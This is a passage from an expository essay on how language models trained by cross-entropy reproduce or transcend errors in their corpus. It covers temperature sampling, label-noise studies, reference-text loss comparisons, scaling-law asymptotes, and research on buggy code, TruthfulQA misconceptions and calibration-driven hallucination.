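A model can also do better than its corpus if the software that generates text changes the model's probabilities before drawing from them, usually by setting a temperature, τ. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and at a temperature near 0 the software nearly always picks the most probable answer.

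Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked when this lets a model outperform everyone whose work it learned from. They assume that k experts are equally likely to have answered each question in the training data, and that the model reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy. Its probabilities are then the average of the experts' probabilities, and its expected score is the average of their scores:

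R(model) = (R₁ + … + R_k)/k.

At a temperature of 1, this model's accuracy is the average of the experts' accuracies, so it cannot beat the best expert. If three experts are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the model is right 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also prove that sampling at low enough temperatures beats the best expert if and only if always choosing the most probable answer would. For example, it beats a single expert who knows every answer but sometimes picks one at random.

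Whether a low temperature helps depends on how the mistakes are distributed. Suppose a model has learned exactly how often people give each answer to two questions. For "17 × 6", 40% of people correctly answer 102, and the rest make slips that lead to twelve different wrong answers, each given by 5% of people. For "2 + 3 × 4", 40% correctly answer 14, and the other 60% work from left to right and get 20.

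| Temperature | Chance of 102 | Chance of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 0.997 | 0.16 |
| near 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the designers always want the right answer, the target mismatch is −ln 0.4, or 0.92 nats, for both questions. Lowering the temperature removes all the random errors on the first question, but makes the model always give the same wrong answer to the second. The floor is 2.16 nats for the first question and 0.67 for the second, so in this example lowering the temperature improves the answers to the question whose text is harder to predict and worsens the answers to the other.

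The correct answer to the first question remains the most probable as long as more than one person in thirteen gets it right. For the second question, more than half must get it right, so a low temperature also removes consistent errors that only a minority makes, as in the Canberra example. In Krestnikov's experiment, right and wrong solutions were equally common, and the software always chose the most probable next character. The models with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of new problems when the errors in their training data were random, and 35.5% when the errors followed a consistent rule.

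Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess. They trained three 50-million-parameter models on online games, limiting the players to ratings of up to 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for the third, and measured the models' ratings in games against a chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At the ordinary temperature of 1, neither outperformed the players it was trained on. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them at any temperature.

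The 1000 model seems to have benefited from avoiding occasional blunders. At the low temperature, it chose the best move in 29.6% of positions, compared with 22.6% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. They found that in common positions, the entropy of players' moves fell as the rating limit rose. This fits their explanation, but entropy also includes variation between equally good moves, so it does not show whether stronger players share more of their mistakes. Three models are also too few to establish a pattern. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement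 as "just denoising of errors" and not as evidence of new abstract reasoning.

### When the writers know different things

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, repeated the test with written facts. They invented people, places and relations between them, and simulated experts who each held some true beliefs and some false ones about these facts. Then they trained GPT-2, a small language model, on paragraphs stating the experts' beliefs. In one experiment, 100 experts were each right about only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1.

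Abreu and colleagues call this "skill denoising" and point out that it fails when people share a misconception. A second route, "skill selection", can still work if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's, and each writes 80% of the text in their own field. Averaged across both fields, each is right 70% of the time. The text is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%, of the time, and so is a model at the floor, even when sampled at a temperature of 1.

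This does not contradict the proof by Zhang and colleagues, which assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that a model sampled as trained can beat both only if

E[ (r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b) ] > 0,

where r is an expert's expected score on a question and g is the probability that the expert is the one who answered it. In other words, the better expert on a question must also tend to be the one who writes about it. The model has still only matched its corpus, but the corpus is better than any of its writers.

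In Abreu and colleagues' test of skill selection, models reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided that there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. But each expert's false beliefs seem to have been random here as well. If so, the experiment does not test the shared misconceptions that motivated it. Abreu and colleagues also tested a third route, skill generalisation, in which a model combines facts that no single expert knows all of. The experts in that test wrote only true facts, so it provides little evidence about errors.

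Independence also seems to matter when models produce the training data. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) compared ways of training models on their own answers, selected by majority vote. The results suggest that voting works better if each model trains on independently generated data, and that giving a single model more data does not provide the same benefit.

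### Wrong labels in classification

Before researchers tested language models, they had found that other neural networks tolerate random errors in their training data. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled image, they added 100 with random labels. Since a random label is right one time in ten, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct. The best network still correctly identified 91% of new digits.

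This is the accuracy of the network's most probable answer. At the floor, the network would give the right digit a probability of 0.11 and each wrong digit 0.10, so sampling an answer would be little better than guessing. The training data are equally bad whether the answer is sampled or chosen as the most probable, and nearly all the improvement comes from choosing the most probable one.

In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove that this works in general when wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes. With K classes, a classifier whose estimates approach the true label probabilities as data increase will eventually classify as accurately as possible if the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K. For ten digits, the limit is 90%, and about 89% of the labels were wrong in the experiment by Rolnick and colleagues.

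Rolnick and colleagues also made one wrong digit more common than the others. With 20 added labels for every correct one, accuracy hardly changed until that digit was almost as common as the right one. However, the network needs more data to find the right answer when there are more random errors. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 correctly labelled images with 10 random labels for each, and about 10,000 with 50.

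With little data, consistent errors can do more damage than random ones, even when they are in the minority. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a language network with 395 million parameters to choose between named options, such as the department that should handle a customer's message. They changed some of the labels on the 2,818 training examples, either to a random wrong option or always to the wrong option that the network most often confused with the right one. With unchanged labels, accuracy on new examples was 86.9%.

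| Labels changed | Replacement | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | random option | −0.2 |
| 20% | random option | −3.4 |
| 40% | random option | −8.7 |
| 20% | same confusable option | −7.4 |

With 20% of the labels wrong, the correct one is still by far the most common, so with unlimited data neither kind of error should affect the top answer. The losses come from the small sample, in which wrong labels are more misleading when they agree with each other. Each figure comes from a single training run. Khan and Misri also point out that their consistent errors differ from the random ones in two ways, because the wrong label is always the same option and that option is easy to confuse with the right one. A simpler classifier based on word and character counts showed the same pattern over three runs, losing 19.5 points with 40% random errors and 35.1 points with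 40% consistent ones.

Language models wrote the examples and the labels, so the experiment provides no evidence about human labelling. But the results hint that mistakes in practice tend to favour the same wrong options. Another model disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. In 16 of its 33 disagreements on questions with several unordered options or a scale, it chose the option that Khan and Misri had used for their consistent errors.

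### Random errors in language models

*Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (2025) describes how to correct a language model's loss for wrong tokens in the training text. The correction requires knowing how often any given token replaces another, and estimating these frequencies requires clean data.

Random noise can have little effect on pre-training, the initial training on a large corpus, even without a correction. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) reports that 5% random noise raised the loss by only 0.2%, and that with 20% noise the loss kept falling as training continued.

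In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers and gave 5% of them random wrong answers. By the end of training, the model reproduced nearly all of these wrong answers, but it still got the first digit right on nearly all new additions. Du and colleagues acknowledge that generalisation would collapse if the share of errors were high enough.

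The model learned to add before it memorised the errors. After 4,000 training steps, it correctly answered almost all the additions it had seen only with wrong answers. After about 5,000 steps, it began to give the wrong answers instead. Even at the end of training, Du and colleagues could read the correct first digit from the activity of an intermediate layer about half the time. The final layer then replaced that digit with the memorised one.

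Stopping training early would have kept most of the errors out of this model, but that does not always work. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Early in training, the networks fitted the random wrong answers sooner than the correct ones. One difference is that Liu and Lu used the whole training set at every step, which they think gives wrong answers a stronger influence at first.

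Liu and Lu also found the correct rule inside networks whose answers were mostly wrong. Each neuron's weights in these networks roughly follow a wave, so Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron. After this filtering, a network trained with 80% random errors answered almost all new problems correctly. This shows that a model's outputs, and therefore its loss, can hide a rule it has learned. But the filter relies on knowing in advance that the correct rule has this wave-like form. Liu and Lu tested only random errors, and a network trained on a consistent false rule could presumably contain that rule just as clearly.

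Random errors also do limited damage when a model learns from rewards instead of imitating text. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes training a model on maths problems and rewarding it when its answer matches the recorded one. The model still did well when 60% of the recorded answers were wrong. When 90% were wrong, it did worse than a model trained on a single problem with a correct answer.

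### Limits of small models and arithmetic

A model that has learned the rule in arithmetic can work out the right answer to a problem it has never seen, because the question determines the answer. The words "The capital of Australia is" don't determine that the answer is Canberra, so a model has to remember the true answer just as it would a false one. The advantage that correct solutions have over random errors in maths could therefore be smaller for facts, or absent.

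Krestnikov used 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs to test whether the findings about random and consistent errors carry over to ordinary prose. In one version, every name in half of the text was replaced consistently, so that France always became Japan. The models preferred the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs, so there was no sign that they filtered out consistent errors in ordinary prose either. The version with random replacements was impossible to interpret because a name has so many possible replacements. Even a model trained only on unaltered paragraphs gave the original name just 5.6% of the total probability it assigned to a list of about 2,800 names. The preference for truth over random errors therefore remains untested in ordinary prose.

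The planted errors are also unusually hard to recognise because right and wrong solutions have the same format and nothing indicates who wrote them. Real prompts often contain such clues, which can steer a model towards good or bad text. Experiments on small models trained on uniform text cannot show which effect is stronger.

It is also unclear how the preference for truth changes as models grow. If it comes from an imperfect fit, it should eventually shrink, but Krestnikov's share against random errors stayed between 54.5% and 56.8% from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, with no clear trend. Those models had seen less than half of their training data, so they may have been too far from the floor for the preference to shrink.

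Arithmetic also lacks the distinction between being true and merely sounding true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests for this distinction by showing a model obviously true or false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and then having it judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During pre-training, the model switched back and forth between judging by truth and judging by plausibility, so further training did not steadily improve its ability to tell truth from plausibility.

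## Loss on a second body of text as a measure of mismatch

The loss that developers minimise doesn't include g, the distribution they want, so a loss can reveal a mismatch only if they measure it on a second body of text that is closer to g. A developer could use articles that specialists have checked, and keep them out of training. If the training corpus repeats a myth that the specialists avoid, a model trained on it will predict the articles badly where the myth would otherwise appear.

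### Why the unknown entropy cancels

Call the distribution of the reference text r. The identity for the loss holds for any text, so a model q has a loss of H(r) + KL(r||q) on the reference text. At the floor of its own corpus, q equals p, and the loss is

H(r) + KL(r||p).

If r equals g, the second term is the target mismatch. But the developer measures only the sum, and H(r) is as hard to estimate as the floor of any other text, so a loss of 2.4 nats per token could come from unpredictable articles that match the corpus or from predictable ones that don't.

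H(r) cancels if she compares models trained on two corpora, p₁ and p₂, on the same reference text. The difference between their losses is

KL(r||p₁) − KL(r||p₂).

In the bull example, the reference text has "movement" 99% of the time, one corpus has it 1% of the time, and another has it half the time. The models trained on these two corpora are both at their floors, and all values except the frequencies are in nats.

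| Frequency of "movement" in the corpus | Loss on own corpus | Loss on reference text | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.056 | 4.559 | 4.503 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.637 |
| Difference | −0.637 | 3.866 | 3.866 |

The model that repeats the myth has the lower loss when each model is measured on its own corpus, but the other model has the lower loss on the reference text. The difference between their losses on the reference text equals the difference between their mismatches.

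Because KL(r||p₂) cannot be negative, the comparison also gives a minimum of 3.866 nats for KL(r||p₁), the mismatch for the worse corpus. The second model could be any model that has not seen the reference text, because no model's expected loss on fresh text can be below H(r). The comparison gives no maximum, so a developer can use it to show that a corpus is far from the reference text but not that it is close.

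A real model's loss is above its floor, so its loss on the reference text has a third term, Σ r(x) ln( p(x)/q(x) ), which can be negative, as can the similar sum weighted by g. Two real models can therefore have different losses on the reference text because one corpus is closer to it, or because one model has learned its corpus less well. To separate these causes, researchers train models of many sizes and extrapolate the loss curve to the point where the third term should vanish.

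### From a constant offset to a curve

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a much less selective collection of web pages. As the loss on WebText2 fell, the losses on the other texts also fell, staying at a "roughly constant offset" from it.

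If the offset stays constant all the way to the floor, it equals

H(r) − H(p) + KL(r||p).

Larger models would then improve equally on both texts and leave the mismatch unchanged, as the theory predicts. But the offset combines the mismatch with the difference in entropy between the texts, so it can be zero even when the texts differ. For example, the offset is zero if WebText2 has an entropy of 2.5 nats per token, Wikipedia has an entropy of 2.2, and the divergence is 0.3.

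Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the relation between two kinds of text in units of data. They took models trained on ordinary language, trained them further on a second kind of text, and calculated how much more of the second text a model of the same size trained only on that text would have needed to reach the same loss. They believe that the exponents in the resulting laws measure how close the two texts are, and that the closeness of A to B can differ from that of B to A. KL divergence also depends on direction. However, the further training changes what the model imitates, so their method doesn't measure the original model's mismatch.

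Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, replaced the constant offset with a curve. They trained 528 models on six corpora and found that a model's loss on a second text roughly follows

loss on second text = K (loss on own corpus − E)^κ + E′.

E is the fitted asymptote for the model's own corpus. E′ is the loss that the best possible model of that corpus would have on the second text, which is H(r) + KL(r||p). K and κ are fitted constants, and the offset is constant if both are 1.

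κ was often close to 1 between corpora, but it was often much lower for question-and-answer tests, where Brandfonbrener and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answer. For models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, κ is 1.08 for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, and 0.36 for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The table shows how far a model would be from its asymptote on each test, in nats per token, calculated from the researchers' fitted constants.

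| Distance from asymptote on FineWeb-Edu | On HellaSwag | On ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 3.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 2.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.89 |

If the formula held that far, a model within 0.01 nats of its corpus's floor would still have a loss on the science answers that could fall by almost 0.9 nats. So a model can be close to its floor on average while the third term remains large on the reference text.

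The asymptotes for HellaSwag provide real values for the comparison between corpora. StarCoder consists of program code and ProofPile 2 of mathematical text, while the other corpora are mostly English prose. All values are in nats per token.

| Training corpus | Asymptote on own corpus | Asymptote on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 2.17 | 2.08 |
| SlimPajama | 1.97 | 2.08 |
| SmolLM Corpus | 1.53 | 2.10 |
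| FineWeb-Edu | 1.97 | 2.12 |
| ProofPile 2 | 1.32 | 2.39 |
| StarCoder | 0.85 | 2.48 |

The entropy of the HellaSwag answers is the same in every row, so StarCoder is 0.40 nats per token further from them than FineWeb is. But StarCoder has by far the lowest asymptote on its own text. Choosing a corpus by that asymptote would therefore select code, an obviously poor choice for training a model on everyday situations.

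The first four rows differ by at most 0.04 nats, which is too little to interpret because switching to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues changes the corpora's own asymptotes by up to the same amount. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call these asymptotes fundamentally difficult to estimate and suspect that poor estimates explain many of their failed fits. Their best method predicted the HellaSwag losses of much larger models with an average error of 1.2%, or 0.03 nats on a loss of 2.5. For ARC-Easy, the best average error was 10.2%.

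When they extrapolated the curves between corpora to their limits, the loss on a second corpus usually stayed well above what training on that corpus would achieve. This was true even of SlimPajama and the SmolLM Corpus, which look similar. We would expect this pattern from a mismatch that no increase in size can remove, but the evidence is an extrapolation.

### Data quality and fitted asymptotes

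If cleaning a corpus brings it closer to good text, the asymptote of the loss on good text should fall. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected data that could test this in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They made 23 versions of a collection of web pages, 14 by filtering out pages such as duplicates or offensive ones, and nine with text that a language model had rewritten. They trained over 2,000 models on these versions and measured the losses on outside text, including books, legal documents and Wikipedia.

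Cleaning changed all five constants of the standard scaling law, and the fitted curves often crossed. The version of the data that gives the lowest loss for small models may therefore not give the lowest loss for large ones. A comparison at one model size is not enough to tell which version is closer to the reference text.

Many of the fitted asymptotes are too low to be a usable measure of mismatch. Ardalani and colleagues give the same expression for the asymptote, the entropy of the outside text plus its divergence from the training text. But 59% of the 299 combinations of training and test text they fitted had an asymptote below 0.1, which is not credible for a sum that includes the entropy of ordinary text. The share below 0.1 was at most 23% for general text such as books and web pages, and at least 92% for code, foreign languages and academic papers. The method therefore fails most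 often for text unlike the training corpus, where the mismatch is presumably largest.

Part of the problem is that there are too few large training runs. The failure rate was 82% for combinations with fewer than 30 runs and 26% for those with more than 45. The versions that Ardalani and colleagues tested with runs of up to 40 billion tokens had asymptotes ranging from 0.05 to 1.35. For ordinary web text and three versions with rewritten text, which had runs of up to 200 billion tokens, the asymptotes ranged from 1.41 to 1.53. Much of this difference is probably due to the longer runs rather than the quality of the text.

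Ardalani and colleagues reduced the failures to 3.3% with a penalty that pulls each asymptote towards

0.05 × ln 2 × (entropy + divergence),

where they calculate the entropy and the divergence in bits from the frequencies of single tokens. This made the predictions more stable, and the differences between filters in the other constants remained. As a measure of mismatch, the new asymptote has two weaknesses. If the sum in brackets is 10 bits, the penalty pulls towards 0.35 nats per token, far below the values of 1.41 to 1.53 from the longer runs. The penalty also contains a divergence between the two texts, so an asymptote that rises with the mismatch may simply reflect the penalty.

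Another of their formulas lets the extra loss from limited model size depend on the amount of training data. On mathematics, code and foreign languages, the fitted extra loss grows with more data. Ardalani and colleagues interpret this as a sign that more text of the wrong kind can make the loss worse. Training also makes the loss worse in the bull example. The constant that determines this growth was often unstable, so the result is only weak evidence.

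### Comparing word counts without a model

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, avoid the problem of imperfect models by comparing texts directly. They count how often each word occurs in a benchmark, which is a set of test questions with known answers, and in a corpus. With Q and P for these two sets of frequencies, their measure is

−Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w) = H(Q) + KL(Q||P).

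This is the loss on the benchmark, in bits per word, of a model that has learned only the corpus's exact word frequencies. H(Q) cancels when comparing corpora on the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues trained models with 3.36 billion parameters on three corpora and compared them on eight benchmarks. On every benchmark, corpora with lower values of this measure produced more accurate models.

The three corpora differ in many other ways, so a second experiment is better evidence. Kim and colleagues ranked the documents within a corpus by how much they raised or lowered the measure for seven benchmarks. They kept between 20% and 100% of the documents and trained on 70 billion tokens each time. Accuracy on those benchmarks rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit drop in the measure with DCLM, a filtered web corpus, and by about 8 points with FineWeb-Edu. Accuracy on four other benchmarks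 showed no consistent trend, so the selected text was better for the seven target benchmarks but not in general.

Copies of the test questions in the corpus explain little of the improvement. Removing DCLM documents that shared a 13-word sequence with the benchmarks reduced the gain from 4.13 points to 3.40.

But word counts cannot detect the kind of fault in the bull example. "The capital is Canberra, not Sydney" and "The capital is Sydney, not Canberra" contain the same words, so the measure has the same value for a corpus full of either sentence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not capture syntax or facts that depend on combinations of words. The measure also failed to rank corpora correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English.

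### From a difference in loss to a difference in answers

Among models trained on the same corpus, loss on that corpus predicts test performance fairly well. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) concludes that two models trained on the same data with similar losses will perform similarly on tests, even if their training differed in other ways. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports the same for models with different architectures. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) used a large model's loss to predict its average error on 17 tests to within one percentage point. This worked only among models trained on the same data, and individual tests were harder to predict.

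When models are trained on different corpora, loss on the test answers is a better guide to their error rates. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that this loss had roughly the same relationship with the error rate for all six of their corpora, whereas the relationship for a model's loss on its own corpus depended on the corpus. This supports the use of reference text, at least if that text consists of the answers one cares about. Even so, the relationship is not simple. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that test performance closely followed a linear scaling law, after a transformation, in only 39% of cases.

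The result also depends on the reference text. Ardalani and colleagues ranked their filtered versions by asymptote on each outside text, and the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.34. Reference text can also share the corpus's faults. Suppose the checked articles have "movement" only 60% of the time. On these articles, a perfect model of a corpus that also has "movement" 60% of the time has a loss of 0.673 nats, and a perfect model of a corpus that has it 90% of the time has a loss of 0.984 nats. The first corpus therefore scores better by 0.311 nats, although its mismatch with the designers' aim is 0.459 nats and the second corpus's is only 0.071.

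Even perfect reference text may contain the relevant sentence too rarely for the loss per token to reveal a difference between models, much as the figure per document hid the difference for spam. In the first example, the two models differed by 3.866 nats on the word after "because of its". If such a sentence appears once in 100,000 tokens of reference text, the average difference is about 0.00004 nats per token, far smaller than the errors in any of the fits above. Yet when a user asks why bulls charge, one model answers correctly half the time and the other once in a hundred times.

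A developer could reveal the difference by measuring the loss only on sentences about bulls, or on a list of common myths. But the developer must know which faults to look for, and someone has to write down the right answers.

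## Language models that reproduce the faults of their corpus

In some studies, researchers have compared models' outputs with written correct answers and found that larger models, which predict text better, behaved worse. The two best-known cases, both from 2021, concern program code and common misconceptions.

### Buggy code after buggy examples

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, a family of OpenAI models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub. The larger models predicted held-out code better. The fitted formula gives a loss of about 0.81 at 300 million parameters and 0.50 at 12 billion. The larger models also solved more of a set of hand-written programming problems at the first attempt, with 28.8% solved at 12 billion parameters and 13.2% at 300 million.

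Chen and colleagues tested the effect of bugs by writing subtly wrong solutions to 30 of these problems. The bugs were slips like counting one step too far or mistyping a character, so the code often ran but gave a wrong answer. Each prompt contained three problems with solutions, followed by a new problem. Codex wrote worse code after three buggy solutions than after three correct ones, and the difference grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no example solutions than with correct ones.

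Suppose half of all programmers are careful and put a bug in 5% of their functions, while the other half are careless and put one in 40%. A model that closely matched the code on GitHub would then use the examples in its prompt as evidence of which kind of programmer is writing.

| Solutions in the prompt | Bug rate of a model that ignores them | Bug rate of a model at the floor |
|---|---|---|
| three correct | 22.5% | 12.0% |
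| none | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| three with bugs | 22.5% | 39.9% |

Both models write bugs in 22.5% of functions when the prompt contains no examples. The model at the floor has a lower loss because it uses the examples, but using them also makes its bug rate 28 percentage points higher with bad prompts than with good ones. The designers would want a bug rate of at most 12.0% in every row, since the model can evidently write code of that quality.

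The growth of the gap is weaker evidence than its existence. If buggy examples made every model fail a quarter of the problems it would otherwise solve, the gap would be 3.3 points for a model that solves 13.2% and 7.2 points for one that solves 28.8%, even though the larger model was no more sensitive to bugs. The widening gap that Chen and colleagues report is therefore compatible with larger models writing better code after every kind of prompt.

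Another possible explanation is that buggy prompts are unusual enough to confuse the model. Chen and colleagues think this unlikely, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they chose common bugs. This is reasonable, but they did not count how often such bugs follow one another in the training text. They also tried only one wording of the instruction, and another might have worked better. Codex learned by imitating code, whereas developers now also train coding assistants in other ways, so the gap from 2021 is no guide to current products.

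### Common misconceptions in larger models

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. When asked "What happens if you smash a mirror?", the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 gave a true but useless answer about mirrors reflecting light, while the largest, with 175 billion parameters, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. In another family, GPT-Neo/J, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The best combination of model and prompt answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

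Lin and colleagues call a wrong answer an "imitative falsehood" if it has a high likelihood in the training text. They expected larger models to repeat more of these, because scaling laws predict that larger models match their training text better. But they expected larger models to make fewer errors that come from limited capability rather than from the training text. For example, GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123, when the correct product is 152,643.

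Part of the trend could come from how Lin and colleagues chose the questions. They tested their first batch on the largest GPT-3 and removed the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. Suppose two equally good models each answer 70% of candidate questions correctly, independently of each other, and we keep only the questions the larger one gets wrong. The larger model then scores zero and the smaller one 70%. Lin and colleagues wrote the other 380 questions without testing them on the model, but they had learned from the first batch what it got wrong. Their best evidence against this explanation is that GPT-Neo/J, which they did not use to select questions, shows a similar trend. This check is not fully independent, because they describe GPT-Neo/J's training text and performance as similar to GPT-3's.

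The scoring also favours models that say little, because an answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, even if it is only "No comment". Of the best model's answers, 21% were both true and informative and 37% were true but uninformative. Only 7% of the person's answers were true but uninformative. Changing the prompt significantly affected how truthful the largest GPT-3 was, but not its share of true and informative answers, so better prompts must have improved truthfulness mostly by producing more uninformative answers. Larger models gave more informative answers, so some of their extra falsehoods may have occurred because they were more likely to answer at all.

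This can't be the whole explanation, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version that compares the probabilities a model assigns to prepared true and false answers. On that version, the GPT-Neo/J model with 6 billion parameters was 12% less truthful than the one with 125 million. However, none of the models did significantly better than random guessing.

Lin and colleagues have better evidence against explanations based on wording. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and on these questions the larger models were more truthful. Paraphrasing the original questions barely changed the scores. Errors in the answer key seem too few to matter much, since an outside researcher disagreed with 7% of a sample of the key and most differences between models were larger than that. The larger models therefore do seem to have trouble with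 the misconceptions themselves, although Lin and colleagues accept that they cannot easily rule out other weaknesses related to meaning.

For the main results, the software always chose the most probable next token, which can exaggerate a small change in the model's probabilities. If the probability of a superstition rises from 45% to 55% and the true answer has the remaining probability, the model goes from always answering correctly to always answering incorrectly.

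Four systems that appeared after the benchmark, including DeepMind's Gopher and OpenAI's InstructGPT, did better than earlier models but still scored well below humans. Lin and colleagues, who report these results in an appendix, credit the improvement to new mechanisms in each system, so it doesn't show that size alone reversed the trend.

Such a reversal would not refute the argument about imitation. Suppose half of all passages about broken mirrors are casual and repeat the superstition 90% of the time, while the other half come from reference works and repeat it 10% of the time. A small model has learned little and puts most of its probability on irrelevant words. A medium model has learned the two answers but not where each occurs, and a large model has also learned where each occurs.

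| Model | Loss in nats | Superstition after a reference-style prompt | Superstition after a casual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | 1.61 | 20% | 20% |
| medium | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| large | 0.33 | 10% | 90% |

The loss falls with each increase in model size. As size increases, the models first repeat more misconceptions and then fewer when given reference-style prompts, but repeat steadily more when given casual prompts. A test with only one kind of prompt would show only one of these trends, even though all three models learn from the same corpus. Whether larger models repeat more misconceptions therefore depends on the prompts as well as on how well the models fit their text.

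### Facts that are too rare to learn

Models also produce many falsehoods that hardly anyone believes. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) explain why good prediction leads to such errors even if the corpus contains no falsehoods. They consider arbitrary facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday and where. If one such statement is removed from the corpus at random, the rest of the corpus lacks it only if it appeared exactly once. The share of statements that appear once therefore estimates how often the next statement in fresh text will be new. This is known as the Good–Turing estimate.

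Suppose that half of the statements of a certain kind in the corpus appear only once. About half of such statements in fresh text will then be new, so a model that is calibrated over whole pieces of information, rather than over tokens, has to give new statements about half of its probability. But the model cannot tell which new statements are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones. Nearly every new statement it writes is therefore false, and about half of all its statements of this kind are wrong.

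Kalai and Vempala turn this into a bound that holds for at least 99% of training sets, under an assumption about how evenly truth is spread over the unseen statements:

rate of falsehoods ≥ m − miscalibration − 300 F/H − 7/√n.

Here m is the share of the n training facts that appear once, F is the number of true facts of the kind in question, and H is the number of possible false ones. The bound is useful only if H is far larger than F. For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound is below zero even if m is 0.2.

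The later bound by Kalai and colleagues is much tighter for birthdays. It subtracts 2/364, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N and a term for miscalibration from m. If the model is calibrated and 20% of the birthdays appear once, at least 8% of its answers are wrong with a million training examples, and at least 18% with a hundred million. The bound approaches about 20% as the corpus grows.

*Innovation* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a calibrated model must state some falsehoods from the claim that it states them at a particular rate. It also notes that without an assumption about how probability is spread over the unseen facts, the error term in Kalai and Vempala's bound grows with the corpus, so the bound becomes vacuous when the corpus is large enough.

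Cross-entropy training encourages calibration, as the slope calculation for "Canberra" illustrated. Both papers reproduce an OpenAI chart that supports this for a large model. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the connection between calibration and false statements directly by deliberately miscalibrating models, so that they put more probability on facts they had learned well. The models then stated fewer falsehoods, so this is another case in which a poorer match to the text went with better behavior.

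But this case differs from the bull example because the corpus is entirely true. The errors therefore belong to the reducible gap, and text that repeats the missing facts would remove them. If the corpus repeats a falsehood, more of the same text only raises the probability the model assigns to it. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get frequently repeated facts wrong. They give the example of article titles, which usually appear in many places, and suggest that models may invent titles for another reason, such as limited capacity.

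A model's loss on right answers does not show whether the model lacks a rare fact or has learned a repeated falsehood. A model that has never seen a birthday and gives every date the same probability has a loss of 5.90 nats on the right one. A model that has learned the myth about bulls perfectly has a loss of 4.61 nats on the right answer, "movement". From these losses alone, a developer could not tell that more text could improve the first result but not the second.

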